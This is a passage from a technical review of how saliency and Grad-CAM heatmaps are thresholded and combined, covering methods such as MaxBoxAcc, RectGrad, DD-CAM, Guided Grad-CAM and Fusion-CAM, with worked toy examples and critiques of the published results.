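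Choosing different boxes can also reduce the error without changing the map. On the ImageNet test set, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues first used one box for each of the top five classes. They then used a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third, a rule they had developed on other labelled photographs. The top-5 error of their GoogLeNet fell from 42.9% to 37.1%, which suggests that a single cutoff often gave a box of the wrong size.

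### When a better cutoff looks like a better map

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, studied networks that locate objects after training only on class labels. Papers after CAM had reported large gains, such as a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Many of the newer methods hid parts of the image or the feature maps during training, which spread the map over more of the object. With a fixed cutoff, the region above the cutoff then covers more of the object, and the box drawn around it grows. A lower cutoff on the original map might produce an equally good box.

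To remove this effect, Choe and colleagues proposed a measure that tries all cutoffs:

MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of BoxAcc(τ).

BoxAcc(τ) is the share of photographs in which the box at cutoff τ overlaps the annotated one by at least half. Each method is scored at its own best cutoff, which is the same for every photograph in the dataset.

Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five newer methods on three networks and three datasets. On the dataset with object outlines, they measured average precision instead of using boxes. CAM averaged 63.8% and the best newer method 64.0%, while a bright spot always placed at the centre scored 52.3%. They also gave every method the same labelled images for tuning and the same training budget, so the cutoff explains only part of the lost gains. They didn't test saliency maps or Grad-CAM, but the findings should still apply to Grad-CAM because it is so closely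 related to CAM.

No cutoff can correct a map that ranks the background above part of the object. In an example from Choe and colleagues, water can be better evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet are. If the water has a value of 0.6 and the feet 0.3, any cutoff that includes the feet also includes the water.

Rescaling affects how well one cutoff works across a dataset. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found that CAM maps quite often have a spot with an exceptionally low value. Rescaling by the minimum then brightens the rest of the map, so the bounding box can cover the whole image. They compared four rescaling rules, each with its own best cutoff. The table gives CAM's accuracy in percent, averaged over three networks and three levels of required overlap.

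| Rescaling rule | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 62.36 | 61.13 |
| Maximum only | 63.50 | 62.37 |
| Minimum and 90th percentile | 63.57 | 60.23 |
| Low percentile and maximum | 64.18 | 64.29 |

Replacing the maximum with the 90th percentile limits the effect of extreme high values but not extreme low ones, which may be why it didn't help on CUB. The last rule, proposed by Kim, Choe and colleagues, subtracts a percentile chosen on separate labelled images, so part of its advantage may come from this extra tuning. Grad-CAM should gain less from the rule because its ReLU already removes negative values.

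### Choosing a cutoff without the test labels

MaxBoxAcc, however, needs the test photographs' annotations to find the best cutoff, so a user with unannotated photographs can't find that cutoff. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that using annotations this way violates the premise of the task, which is to locate objects without them.

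Choosing the cutoff on annotated validation images can give nearly the same accuracy as choosing it on the test set. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) compared the two for CAM on a ResNet-50. Using the validation images reduced accuracy from 70.40% to 69.20% on CUB and from 64.06% to 63.88% on ImageNet.

The quality of the validation boxes matters more. When the study used automatically proposed boxes to choose both the model and the cutoff, accuracy on CUB was still about 68% and 69% with two proposal methods, but fell to 22.79% with a third, selective search. The models chosen with selective search would have reached 61.20% with the best test-set cutoff, so most of the loss came from the cutoff. A few correctly annotated images are therefore worth having, even for a network that needs no boxes in training.

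### Grad-CAM cutoffs for skin lesions

A single cutoff may not suit every structure in the same kind of image. In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with dermatologists' outlines of five visual features that can indicate skin cancer. They used 1,963 images of melanomas and moles, each with at least one of these features. They rescaled each map from a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 to the range 0 to 1 and tried 11 cutoffs from 0 to 1.

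The best cutoff ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across the five features on VGG-16 and from 0.3 to 0.7 on ResNet-50. When the researchers combined the outlines of all five features, the best cutoff was 0.5 on VGG-16 and 0.3 on ResNet-50. Feature size may explain some of the variation. On ResNet-50, the best cutoff was 0.7 for milia-like cysts, which are small spots, and 0.3 for pigment networks, which can spread across a lesion.

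For one melanoma image, the overlap with VGG-16 changed gradually with the cutoff. It was 0.064 at a cutoff of 0, which keeps the whole image, rose to 0.242 at 0.5 and 0.243 at 0.6, then fell to 0.059 at 0.9. Several cutoffs near the best one would have worked almost equally well on this image.

Even at the best cutoffs, the average overlap with the combined outlines was only 0.132 on VGG-16 and 0.136 on ResNet-50. The best systems trained to outline these features scored about 0.307 in a 2018 challenge. The best cutoff here is the one that most closely matches a dermatologist's outline, and it may not mark what the classifier used.

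Nunnari and colleagues also found that VGG-16's overlap was lower for misclassified melanomas (0.086) than for correctly classified ones (0.135). They suggest that a doctor might notice a wrong diagnosis because the map marks unexpected areas. ResNet-50 showed no significant difference, so this warning sign may not appear with another network.

Because nobody can calculate the best cutoff in advance, Nunnari and colleagues recommend letting dermatologists adjust it. They could then see how the highlighted region changes with the cutoff, which a single mask can't show. But a doctor could also stop at the cutoff that matches the region they expected, so the interface should probably start from a fixed setting and also show the full heatmap.

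### Cutting during the backward pass

Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that removing low values from a finished saliency map comes too late, because background gradients have already grown during backpropagation to the pixels. Their method, RectGrad, instead applies a cutoff τ at every ReLU. If a is the ReLU's output and R is the signal it receives during backpropagation, the ReLU passes back R when a × R > τ and 0 otherwise.

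RectGrad applies a quantile cutoff in each layer, setting the threshold τ to a chosen percentile of that layer's a × R values. At the pixels, it multiplies the remaining signal by the input and removes negative values. With τ = 0 at every layer, the map equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative values removed.

In the small network, the products of activation and gradient are 8, 0, 0 and 0 for the first feature map and 1, −2, −1 and −4 for the second. With a threshold of 0, RectGrad keeps only the 8 and the 1, both from the top-left patch. The final map is [4, 0; 1, 4] in that patch and zero elsewhere. RectGrad can thus separate pixels with the same gradient magnitude, which no cutoff on the finished saliency map could do. Raising the threshold to 3 also removes the 1 from the second feature map, and the patch becomes [4, 0; 0, 4].

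RectGrad's maps still depend on the chosen percentile, although on photographs changing it between 20 and 80 had little effect, probably because most activations are zero and the threshold τ stays near zero. Between 80 and 90, maps of a butterfly highlighted nearby flowers or grass as well as the butterfly, while above 95 they highlighted mainly the spots on its wings.

To make the comparison fairer, Kim, Seo and colleagues also cut the finished maps of other methods at the 95th percentile. In their test, every training image had a useless patch of random pixels in one corner. Most of the cut maps still gave the patch a noticeable share of the importance, while a version of RectGrad gave it the least. This supports cutting at every layer, as RectGrad does, but the test rewards any method that removes weak signals, including ones the network uses.

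They also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was almost the same for RectGrad (0.5385) and input × gradient (0.5408). It was 0.5568 for the saliency map and 0.5562 for a random ranking. The test may have put the thresholded maps at a disadvantage. The smallest removal was 10% of pixels, so if the maps kept only their top 5%, they had no ranking for at least half of the pixels removed.

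RectGrad discards negative evidence, as guided backpropagation does. Guided backpropagation tends to recover the input image, and Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that RectGrad avoids this because it breaks assumptions in the proof that explains the tendency. This shows only that the proof doesn't apply to RectGrad, which could still recover the image for other reasons. Their better evidence is that RectGrad's maps usually changed when a nearly invisible alteration to the image made the network predict another class.

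### Searching for a set that preserves the decision

None of these cutoffs is based on whether the part it keeps is enough for the network's prediction. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by searching for a small set of feature maps that preserves the predicted class when all the others are set to zero. For vision transformers, it uses patch tokens instead of feature maps.

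The search uses delta debugging, a method programmers use to find which parts of an input cause a crash. It splits the feature maps into two groups and sets one group to zero. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and continues with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it tries smaller ones. The search ends when removing any single remaining feature map would change the prediction. Khadka and colleagues call such a set 1-minimal. A smaller set may still exist, but finding the smallest one is computationally infeasible in general.

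DD-CAM then weights each remaining feature map by how much the class score drops without it, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the result. Suppose the small network has a second class whose score is always 1. The first class scores 2 with both feature maps, so it wins. It also wins with only the first map, where it scores 8. It scores −6 with only the second map and 0 with neither, so the search keeps the first map.

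The resulting heatmap is a copy of that feature map, [4, 0; 1, 0]. After rescaling, the bottom-left patch has a value of 0.25, compared with 0.14 in Grad-CAM. A 15% cutoff would now also keep this patch, even though it lowers the score. The search finds which channels are sufficient but not which locations, because each channel still has one weight for the whole image.

For networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, Khadka and colleagues test each feature map only once and claim the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't hold in general. Suppose three feature maps add 3, 3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total of 2. Removing either of the first two makes the lead negative, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third, and the lead rises to 6. The search could now remove either remaining map without changing the prediction, but it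 has already tested both and doesn't test them again.

On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's average overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next-best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. Overlap depends on the cutoff as well as the map, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret unless each method uses its own best cutoff. On ImageNet, the gain over Grad-CAM was smaller for networks with one linear layer. Showing the network only the highlighted parts lowered its confidence by 13.9% with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM. DD-CAM took about 64 times as long.

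### What a mask leaves out

In a binary mask, a pixel just above the cutoff looks the same as the peak, and a pixel just below it looks the same as one with no importance. The mask doesn't show whether importance drops steeply at the boundary or changes gradually, in which case a slightly different cutoff would move the boundary a long way. It also doesn't show how strong the evidence was or whether a region outside the mask had no effect or counted against the class.

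Trying every cutoff keeps the ranking of the pixels. Choe and colleagues do this when they have outlines of the objects. At each cutoff they compute precision, the share of kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall, the share of the object that the mask keeps. Their summary measure, PxAP, adds up precision over the increases in recall as the cutoff falls:

PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)].

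Suppose the top-left patch of the small image is the object. The highest cutoff on the saliency map keeps two correct pixels, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The next keeps ten pixels, for a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. PxAP is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Grad-CAM ranks all four correct pixels above the others whether upsampling copies or interpolates the cells, so its PxAP is 1 in both cases. A fixed 15% cutoff would have made the interpolated map look much worse.

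Sweeping the cutoff is therefore better for comparing methods, especially a pixel-level map with a coarse one. It also suits cases where we don't know how serious a mistake would be. A doctor looking for every suspicious area needs high recall, while someone cropping a photograph may prefer high precision. However, PxAP still depends on the arbitrary choice of how to rescale the maps, because it applies each cutoff to all the images together. In Kim, Choe and colleagues' tests, CAM's average PxAP ranged from 57.21% to 61.37% across the four rescaling rules.

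A program that has to draw a single box still needs a single cutoff. It is safest to choose that cutoff on annotated images outside the test set, with the same network, layer, rescaling and upsampling that the program will use. Showing the masks at slightly lower and higher cutoffs would reveal whether the box depends on that choice.

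## What is gained and lost by multiplying or averaging the maps?

A saliency map has fine detail, but its bright pixels are scattered over the image. Grad-CAM marks a region but can't show which pixels in it matter. Combining the two might keep the detail inside the region and remove the scatter outside it. Whether this works depends on how the maps are combined and whether their errors differ.

### Rules for combining two maps

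Let s(x) be the saliency value at pixel x and g(x) the Grad-CAM value after upsampling. Both are zero or positive. The usual rules are:

- **Product:** s(x) × g(x).
- **Weighted geometric mean:** s(x)^w × g(x)^(1−w), with w between 0 and 1.
- **Weighted average:** w × s(x) + (1 − w) × g(x).
- **Minimum or maximum:** the smaller or larger of the two values, after dividing each map by its own maximum.

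If either map is zero at a pixel, the product and the geometric mean are also zero there, however high the other map's value is. The average is zero only where both maps are zero.

Rescaling one map can change how pixels rank in the average, but not in the product. If every saliency value doubles, so does every product, and a relative or quantile cutoff keeps the same pixels. For the average, suppose one input pixel of the small network has saliency s = 1 and Grad-CAM value g = 0, and another has s = 0 and g = 0.5. Their equal-weight averages are 0.5 and 0.25. If we divide the saliency map by 10, the averages become 0.05 and 0.25, so the second pixel now ranks higher.

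The product is sensitive to other kinds of rescaling. Subtracting a map's minimum sets its lowest pixel to zero, which removes that pixel from the product. Negative values can also mislead, because two of them multiply to a positive. In the bottom-right patch of the small network, Grad-CAM before its ReLU is −2 and input × gradient is [0, −2; −2, 0]. Their product is [0, 4; 4, 0], so the patch that lowers the score most appears to raise it.

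A spiky map also tends to determine how pixels rank in the product. Suppose one pixel has a saliency value of 2 and a Grad-CAM value of 1, and another has values of 40 and 0.2. Their products are 2 and 8, so the second pixel ranks higher, as it does in the saliency map. A geometric mean with a weight of w = 0.25 on the saliency map gives 1.19 and 0.75, so the first pixel ranks higher, as it does in Grad-CAM.

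### The small network

Grad-CAM's map is [3.5, 0; 0.5, 0]. Copying each cell's value to its four pixels and multiplying by the saliency map gives [7, 3.5; 3.5, 7] in the top-left patch, [0, 0.5; 0.5, 0] in the bottom-left, and zero in the two right-hand patches. The table shows how each rule distributes the map's total.

| Map | Share in the top-left patch | Share in the two right-hand patches |
|---|---|---|
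| Saliency map | 50% | 33% |
| Grad-CAM | 87.5% | 0% |
| Product | 95% | 0% |
| Geometric mean, w = 0.5 | 86% | 0% |
| Minimum | 91% | 0% |
| Average, each map summing to 1 | 69% | 17% |
| Maximum | 55% | 27% |

The product puts a larger share of its total in the supporting patch than either map does alone, but some of this gain comes from higher contrast rather than new information. Squaring the Grad-CAM map, without using the saliency map, raises the patch's share from 87.5% to 98%. The geometric mean ranks the pixels exactly as the product does, but it puts a slightly smaller share in the patch than Grad-CAM does.

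Interpolation weakens the effect because it spreads Grad-CAM's peak into the neighbouring patches, so multiplying the maps no longer removes everything there. The top-left patch's share of the product falls to 88%, compared with its 68% share of the interpolated Grad-CAM map.

The product adds detail within the top-left patch, where Grad-CAM gives all four pixels the same value. This detail shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not whether the pixel supports the class. The patch's top-right pixel gets 3.5, although brightening it would lower the score.

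When two maps are averaged, the share of the total that falls in a given region always lies between the shares for the two original maps. When they are multiplied, the share can be higher or lower than both. For example, consider three pixels, the first two on the object, with saliency values of 4, 0 and 2 and Grad-CAM values of 0, 4 and 2. Each map has two-thirds of its total on the object, and so does their average, but their product is 0, 0 and 4, which is entirely off the object. Multiplying therefore helps when both maps are high on the same object pixels but on different background pixels, and it hurts when the only pixels where both are high are in the background.

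### Cutting before or after multiplying

If we threshold each map separately and keep the pixels that pass both cutoffs, we get the intersection of the two masks. At a 10% relative cutoff, the small network's saliency mask has 10 pixels and its Grad-CAM mask has 8, of which 6 are in both. If we instead multiply the maps first and threshold the product at 10% of its maximum, only 4 pixels remain, because the two in the bottom-left patch have products of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

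Adjusting the cutoff on the product of two maps can't always reproduce the intersection of their masks. Suppose each map has a maximum of 1, and two pixels have the value pairs (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). With a cutoff of 0.4 on each map, only the second pixel passes both. But the products are 0.27 and 0.25, so any cutoff on the product that keeps the second pixel also keeps the first. Thresholding the element-wise minimum at 0.4 gives the intersection, and thresholding the element-wise maximum at 0.4 gives the union.

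With quantile cutoffs, the size of the intersection is hard to predict. If each mask keeps the top 5% of pixels, their overlap can be anything from nothing to 5% of the image. For two unrelated maps, it would be about 0.25%, or 125 pixels in a 224×224 image.

Another option is to threshold only the Grad-CAM map and keep the original saliency values inside the mask. In the small network, a 10% cutoff puts 75% of the remaining saliency in the top-left patch, and a 15% cutoff puts all of it there. The plain product avoids this jump because it dims the bottom-left patch gradually.

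### Evidence that the product erases

Grad-CAM can give zero to a region that supports the class, and the product then erases that region. Suppose the second feature map's head weights change to V2 = [−1, −2; −2, 1] and everything else stays the same. The patches now contribute 7, −4, −2 and 4, for a class score of 5. The bottom-right patch supplies more than a third of the positive evidence, and blackening it would lower the score to 1.

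The average gradients are 1 and −1, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum is [3, −2; 0, −4] and its map is [3, 0; 0, 0]. The saliency map has nonzero values in the bottom-right patch, where the gradient is [0, 1; 1, 0]. Grad-CAM is zero there, so multiplying the maps removes those values, and no cutoff on the product can recover them.

Averaging keeps the bottom-right patch but doesn't show that it supports the class. If each map sums to 1, that patch gets 5.6% of the average, while the two patches that lower the score get 11% each, so a viewer would have no reason to pick out the bottom-right one.

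Using HiResCAM as the coarse map solves the problem in this example. It keeps the gradient of each cell and gives [7, 0; 0, 4]. Multiplying this by the saliency map leaves the bottom-right patch visible. Because the error came from averaging the gradients, replacing the faulty map is better than combining it with another.

### Guided Grad-CAM

The best-known product of two maps is Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the upsampled Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map instead of a saliency map. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map that was both detailed and specific to the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation drew nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Grad-CAM separated the two animals but didn't show why the network classified the cat as a tiger cat. In the product for "tiger cat", the cat's stripes, ears and eyes stood out and the dog disappeared.

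The product doesn't show that the stripes affected the score. Its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which highlights prominent edges for almost any class. Grad-CAM only selects the area, so stripes there would probably appear whether or not the network used them. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, its Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two annotated categories. They then used each of four methods to make maps for 90 image-category pairs. For each map, nine online workers chose which of the two categories it depicted.

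Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so guided backpropagation did no better than chance. It isn't clear that it did worse, because the nine answers about each map are not independent. If workers always agreed about a map, the test would amount to 90 answers per method, with a standard error of about 5 points.

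Deconvolution alone scored 53.33%. Selvaraju and colleagues report 61.23% for both Guided Grad-CAM and the product of deconvolution and Grad-CAM, but they also write that Guided Grad-CAM did best of all, so one of the figures may be a misprint. They chose guided backpropagation for the product because its maps had fewer artefacts, even though deconvolution alone helped people identify the class better than guided backpropagation alone.

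These results show that multiplying guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM makes it more specific to the class. We can't tell from them whether the product is better than Grad-CAM, because no group of workers saw Grad-CAM alone. A Grad-CAM heatmap laid over the photograph might have been enough for them to answer the question.

In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not use the predictions to tell which network was better. Ratings ran from −2 to +2, and positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

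Workers may have preferred VGG-16's maps for their appearance. AlexNet's first layer has large filters with a stride of 4, which can make a pixel-level map look coarser whatever the network has learned. The study included only one pair of networks, so its results can't show whether workers recognised the better classifier or just preferred the look of its maps. Comparing maps from untrained versions of the two networks would have helped. The study again did not test Grad-CAM alone.

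**Agreement with occlusion.** The third test did include Grad-CAM alone. Selvaraju and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each map's values and the occlusion results on 2,510 photographs.

| Map | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, which produces Guided Grad-CAM, raised its correlation by only 0.007. Grad-CAM alone already had nearly all of Guided Grad-CAM's advantage over guided backpropagation. Readers can easily miss this in *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?*, a short version of the work, because Selvaraju and colleagues list only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM there.

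The test may undervalue fine detail, because it compares whole patches and doesn't measure which pixels within a patch matter. All the correlations are also low. Even 0.261 means the map's ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the occlusion ranking.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Guided Grad-CAM to examine VGG-16's mistakes, by comparing the map for the predicted class with the map for the correct one. When the network called a photograph of a volcano a sandbar, the sandbar map marked the foreground and the volcano map marked the volcano. This comparison helps find ambiguous photographs, but the useful information is the location, which Grad-CAM supplies by itself.

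### Sums and products across layers

Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps that one method had produced at different layers of the same network. If mⱼ is the map from layer j and γⱼ is that layer's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the two combinations are

M = Σⱼ γⱼ × mⱼ and M = Πⱼ mⱼ^γⱼ.

These are the weighted average and the weighted geometric mean, extended to more than two maps. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the weights. One gave every layer the same weight, and another increased the weight steadily with depth. A third used the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations. The last used the feature spread, which measures how much a layer's average activations vary between images.

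They compared the best combination with the best single layer in the pointing game on VOC07, for nine methods, two networks and two sets of images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the methods. Selective NormGrad multiplies gradient by activation in each channel, discards the negative products and takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the rest.

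| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | +1.0 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
| Selective NormGrad | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.2 | +0.3 | −6.0 | −6.2 |
| Gradient magnitude | −0.6 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | −1.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Across all nine methods, the best combination beat the best single layer in 13 of 36 comparisons, tied in 1 and lost in 22. Eight of the 13 wins came from gradient × activation and selective NormGrad. These were the only two methods that improved consistently, although Rebuffi and colleagues write that combining layers consistently improves several methods. Combining layers of gradient × activation gave the highest accuracy of any method on both networks and both sets of images.

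Grad-CAM probably loses so much on VGG-16 because its early-layer maps are poor, whereas those of gradient × activation can add finer detail to the last layer's map.

Products mostly did better than sums. For gradient × activation and selective NormGrad, the product had the higher accuracy in 25 of 32 comparisons that used the same weights, including all eight with weights based on classifier accuracy. But the choice of weights mattered more. Weighting by feature spread gave gradient × activation its largest gain across all images on ResNet-50, 1.01 points with a product, but lowered its accuracy by 2.92 points on VGG-16 and by 6.80 on the difficult images. In VGG-16, the spread falls in the last two layers even though the features there separate the classes better.

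The gains in the table are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the test images to pick the best of eight combinations. They also picked the best single layer this way, which partly offsets this bias. None of these experiments multiplied a saliency map by a Grad-CAM map, so they can't show whether that product improves localisation.

### Averaging different methods

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, averaged maps from five methods: saliency maps, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They first scaled each map to sum to 1.

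Their argument for averaging assumes that a true map T exists. If E₁, …, E_J are the maps from J methods and Ē is their average, then

(1/J) × Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + (1/J) × Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖².

The left side is the methods' mean squared error. The last term measures how much the methods disagree. It can't be negative, so the averaged map's error is never larger than the methods' mean error, and the difference between the two grows as the methods disagree more.

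However, the best method can still have a smaller error than the averaged map. In the original small network, all of the positive evidence is in the top-left patch, so we can take [1, 0; 0, 0] as the true map. The saliency map's shares by patch are [0.5, 0.17; 0.17, 0.17] and Grad-CAM's are [0.875, 0; 0.125, 0]. Their squared errors are 0.333 and 0.031, with a mean of 0.182. The averaged map has an error of 0.133, which is below the mean error but more than four times Grad-CAM's. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the methods make.

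Rieger and Hansen's average did better than the theory guarantees. They divided each ImageNet photograph into about 300 segments, replaced the segments in the order given by each map, and scored the map by how quickly the network's output fell, with higher scores being better.

| Map | Inception | ResNet101 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
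| Guided backpropagation | 73.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| Average of five methods | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 |

The average beat every individual method on four networks and tied with guided backpropagation on ResNet50. The best individual method was Grad-CAM on three networks, guided backpropagation on one and SmoothGrad on one. Averaging is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which method suits a network. Rieger and Hansen also tried dividing the average at each pixel by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which reduces values where the methods disagree. This raised the scores by at most 0.5.

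The test provides less evidence about whether the average reflects what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation tied for first on ResNet50, yet its maps can stay largely the same when all of a network's weights are randomised. It supplies a fifth of the average's total, so some of the average may be equally insensitive to the weights. Rieger and Hansen didn't test the average this way.

The test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was different. It removed random sets of pixels and compared the fall in the classifier's output with the sum of those pixels' values on the map. Averaging the maps was among the best methods on both datasets but was clearly ahead only on Fashion-MNIST. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did considerably worse than the other methods, so on small images it may be better to leave them out of the average.

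They also averaged every pair of methods on ResNet101, and each average scored better than the mean of its two methods' scores. These pairs should include saliency maps with Grad-CAM, so this is the closest test of averaging the two. But an average can score better than that mean and still score worse than the better of the two methods.

Averaging can also protect a map from an attacker who invisibly alters an image to make its map resemble another image's. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, averaged the maps from saliency mapping, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16. Even when the attacker knew exactly how the maps were combined, the averaged map changed less than the map from any single method.

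In the 2019 version of this experiment, which used 100 images, attacks raised the correlation with the attacker's target map by 0.54 for the average and by 0.74 to 0.82 for individual methods. Averaging reduced the attacks' effect but didn't eliminate it. The average contained no Grad-CAM map, so the result may not apply to a combination of saliency and Grad-CAM.

### Putting the maps on the same scale

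Even when two maps have the same total, the spikier one can determine where their average peaks. The exponential saliency map from the discussion of cutoffs has a maximum about 11 times its mean, while the bell-shaped Grad-CAM map's maximum is about 5 times its mean. After both are scaled to sum to 1, the highest point of their average will usually be a saliency spike. Dividing each map by its maximum instead prevents this but gives Grad-CAM about twice the saliency map's total.

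*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) proposes transforming every map to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before averaging. This stops extreme pixels from dominating, but it also discards information about how far a peak stood above the rest of its map. Rieger and Hansen made every map sum to 1, so the paper is wrong to describe their method as averaging without balancing the scales.

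*Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) combines Grad-CAM with the finer-grained DeepLIFT, using both an equal-weight average and the element-wise maximum. The average halves the strength of any detail that appears in only one map. The maximum keeps such details at full strength, but it does the same for each map's noise.

### Combining the calculations

Researchers can also combine two methods by using one inside the other, instead of combining their finished maps. Nielsen, Epifano and colleagues, in *Performance Evaluation of Combination Methods of Saliency Mapping Algorithms*, replaced the gradient inside Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation. They also averaged guided backpropagation over noisy copies of the image.

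One study compared saliency methods and their combinations using ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over the three datasets, the leading methods were SmoothGrad, smoothed guided backpropagation, and guided backpropagation inside Integrated Gradients. The study concludes that combinations generally do better, although plain SmoothGrad was also among the leaders.

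A combined map that looks cleaner isn't necessarily better at finding the pixels a classifier needs. Guided backpropagation inside Integrated Gradients was among the best methods on ROAR, but the researchers rated its visual coherence as low on MNIST, very low on CIFAR-10 and medium on Tiny ImageNet.

### Fusion-CAM

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combined Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which finds its channel weights by masking the image. They object to multiplying such maps because a value near zero in either one can erase a relevant region. Their method adds the maps instead:

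1. Set the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM's pixels to zero.
2. Multiply the photograph by each map, and use the resulting class score, minus the score for a black image, as that map's weight.
3. Add the weighted maps.
4. Weight this sum by its own score, then compare it with the weighted Score-CAM map at each pixel. Use a value near the larger of the two where they are close, and a value near their average where they differ strongly.

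The researchers added these steps one at a time on ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by the finished map and measured the average percentage drop in the network's confidence, counting any rise as zero. They also counted how often confidence rose.

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Photographs with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 30.15% |
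| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 32.85% |
| Plain sum | 17.96% | 36.75% |
| Sum after removing low Grad-CAM values | 17.10% | 36.95% |
| Weighted sum | 15.26% | 38.55% |
| Full method | 13.25% | 42.25% |

The plain sum beat either map alone, and weighting improved it further. Removing low values helped only slightly. Without that step, the full method's average drop rose from 13.25% to 13.73%. Removing the lowest 90% of Grad-CAM's pixels raised it to 19.08%, close to the result for Score-CAM alone.

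The last step raises pixels where the two maps moderately disagree, although Dekdegue and colleagues explain it as reinforcing pixels where they agree. If the two values at a pixel differ by d, the result is their average plus d(1 − d)/2. The increase is largest when d is 0.5, as with values of 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65 and give 0.775. Nothing is added to the average when the values are equal or when they are 1 and 0, so two values of 0.8 give 0.8, and values of 1 and 0 give 0.5. The two inputs also aren't independent, because the weighted sum already contains the Score-CAM map.

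The average drop also favours broad maps. A map of all 1s leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect drop of zero. A product would be at a disadvantage, because multiplying two values between 0 and 1 never gives more than the smaller one, so the photograph becomes darker. Breadth alone doesn't explain the full method's results, since a uniform map would never raise the network's confidence, and the full method raised it most often.

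Fusion-CAM's broader maps may also have helped it on insertion, where it scored 67.12, compared with 61.19 for Grad-CAM. On deletion, where lower scores are better, Fusion-CAM did slightly worse, scoring 19.26 compared with 18.23 for Grad-CAM.

Replacing Grad-CAM with XGrad-CAM made the fused map worse, raising the average drop from 13.25% to 14.91%, although XGrad-CAM did better alone. On a standard ResNet-50, the two methods give identical maps at the layer just before global average pooling, so the maps must come from another layer or the implementations must differ in some other way. The result could mean that the best map to combine with Score-CAM isn't the best single map, but it may not be caused by the difference between the two formulas.

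Fusion-CAM took about 3.5 seconds per image on average, nearly all of it spent computing Score-CAM, while Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds. Both of the maps it combines come from feature maps, so its results don't show what happens when a pixel-level saliency map is included in the sum.
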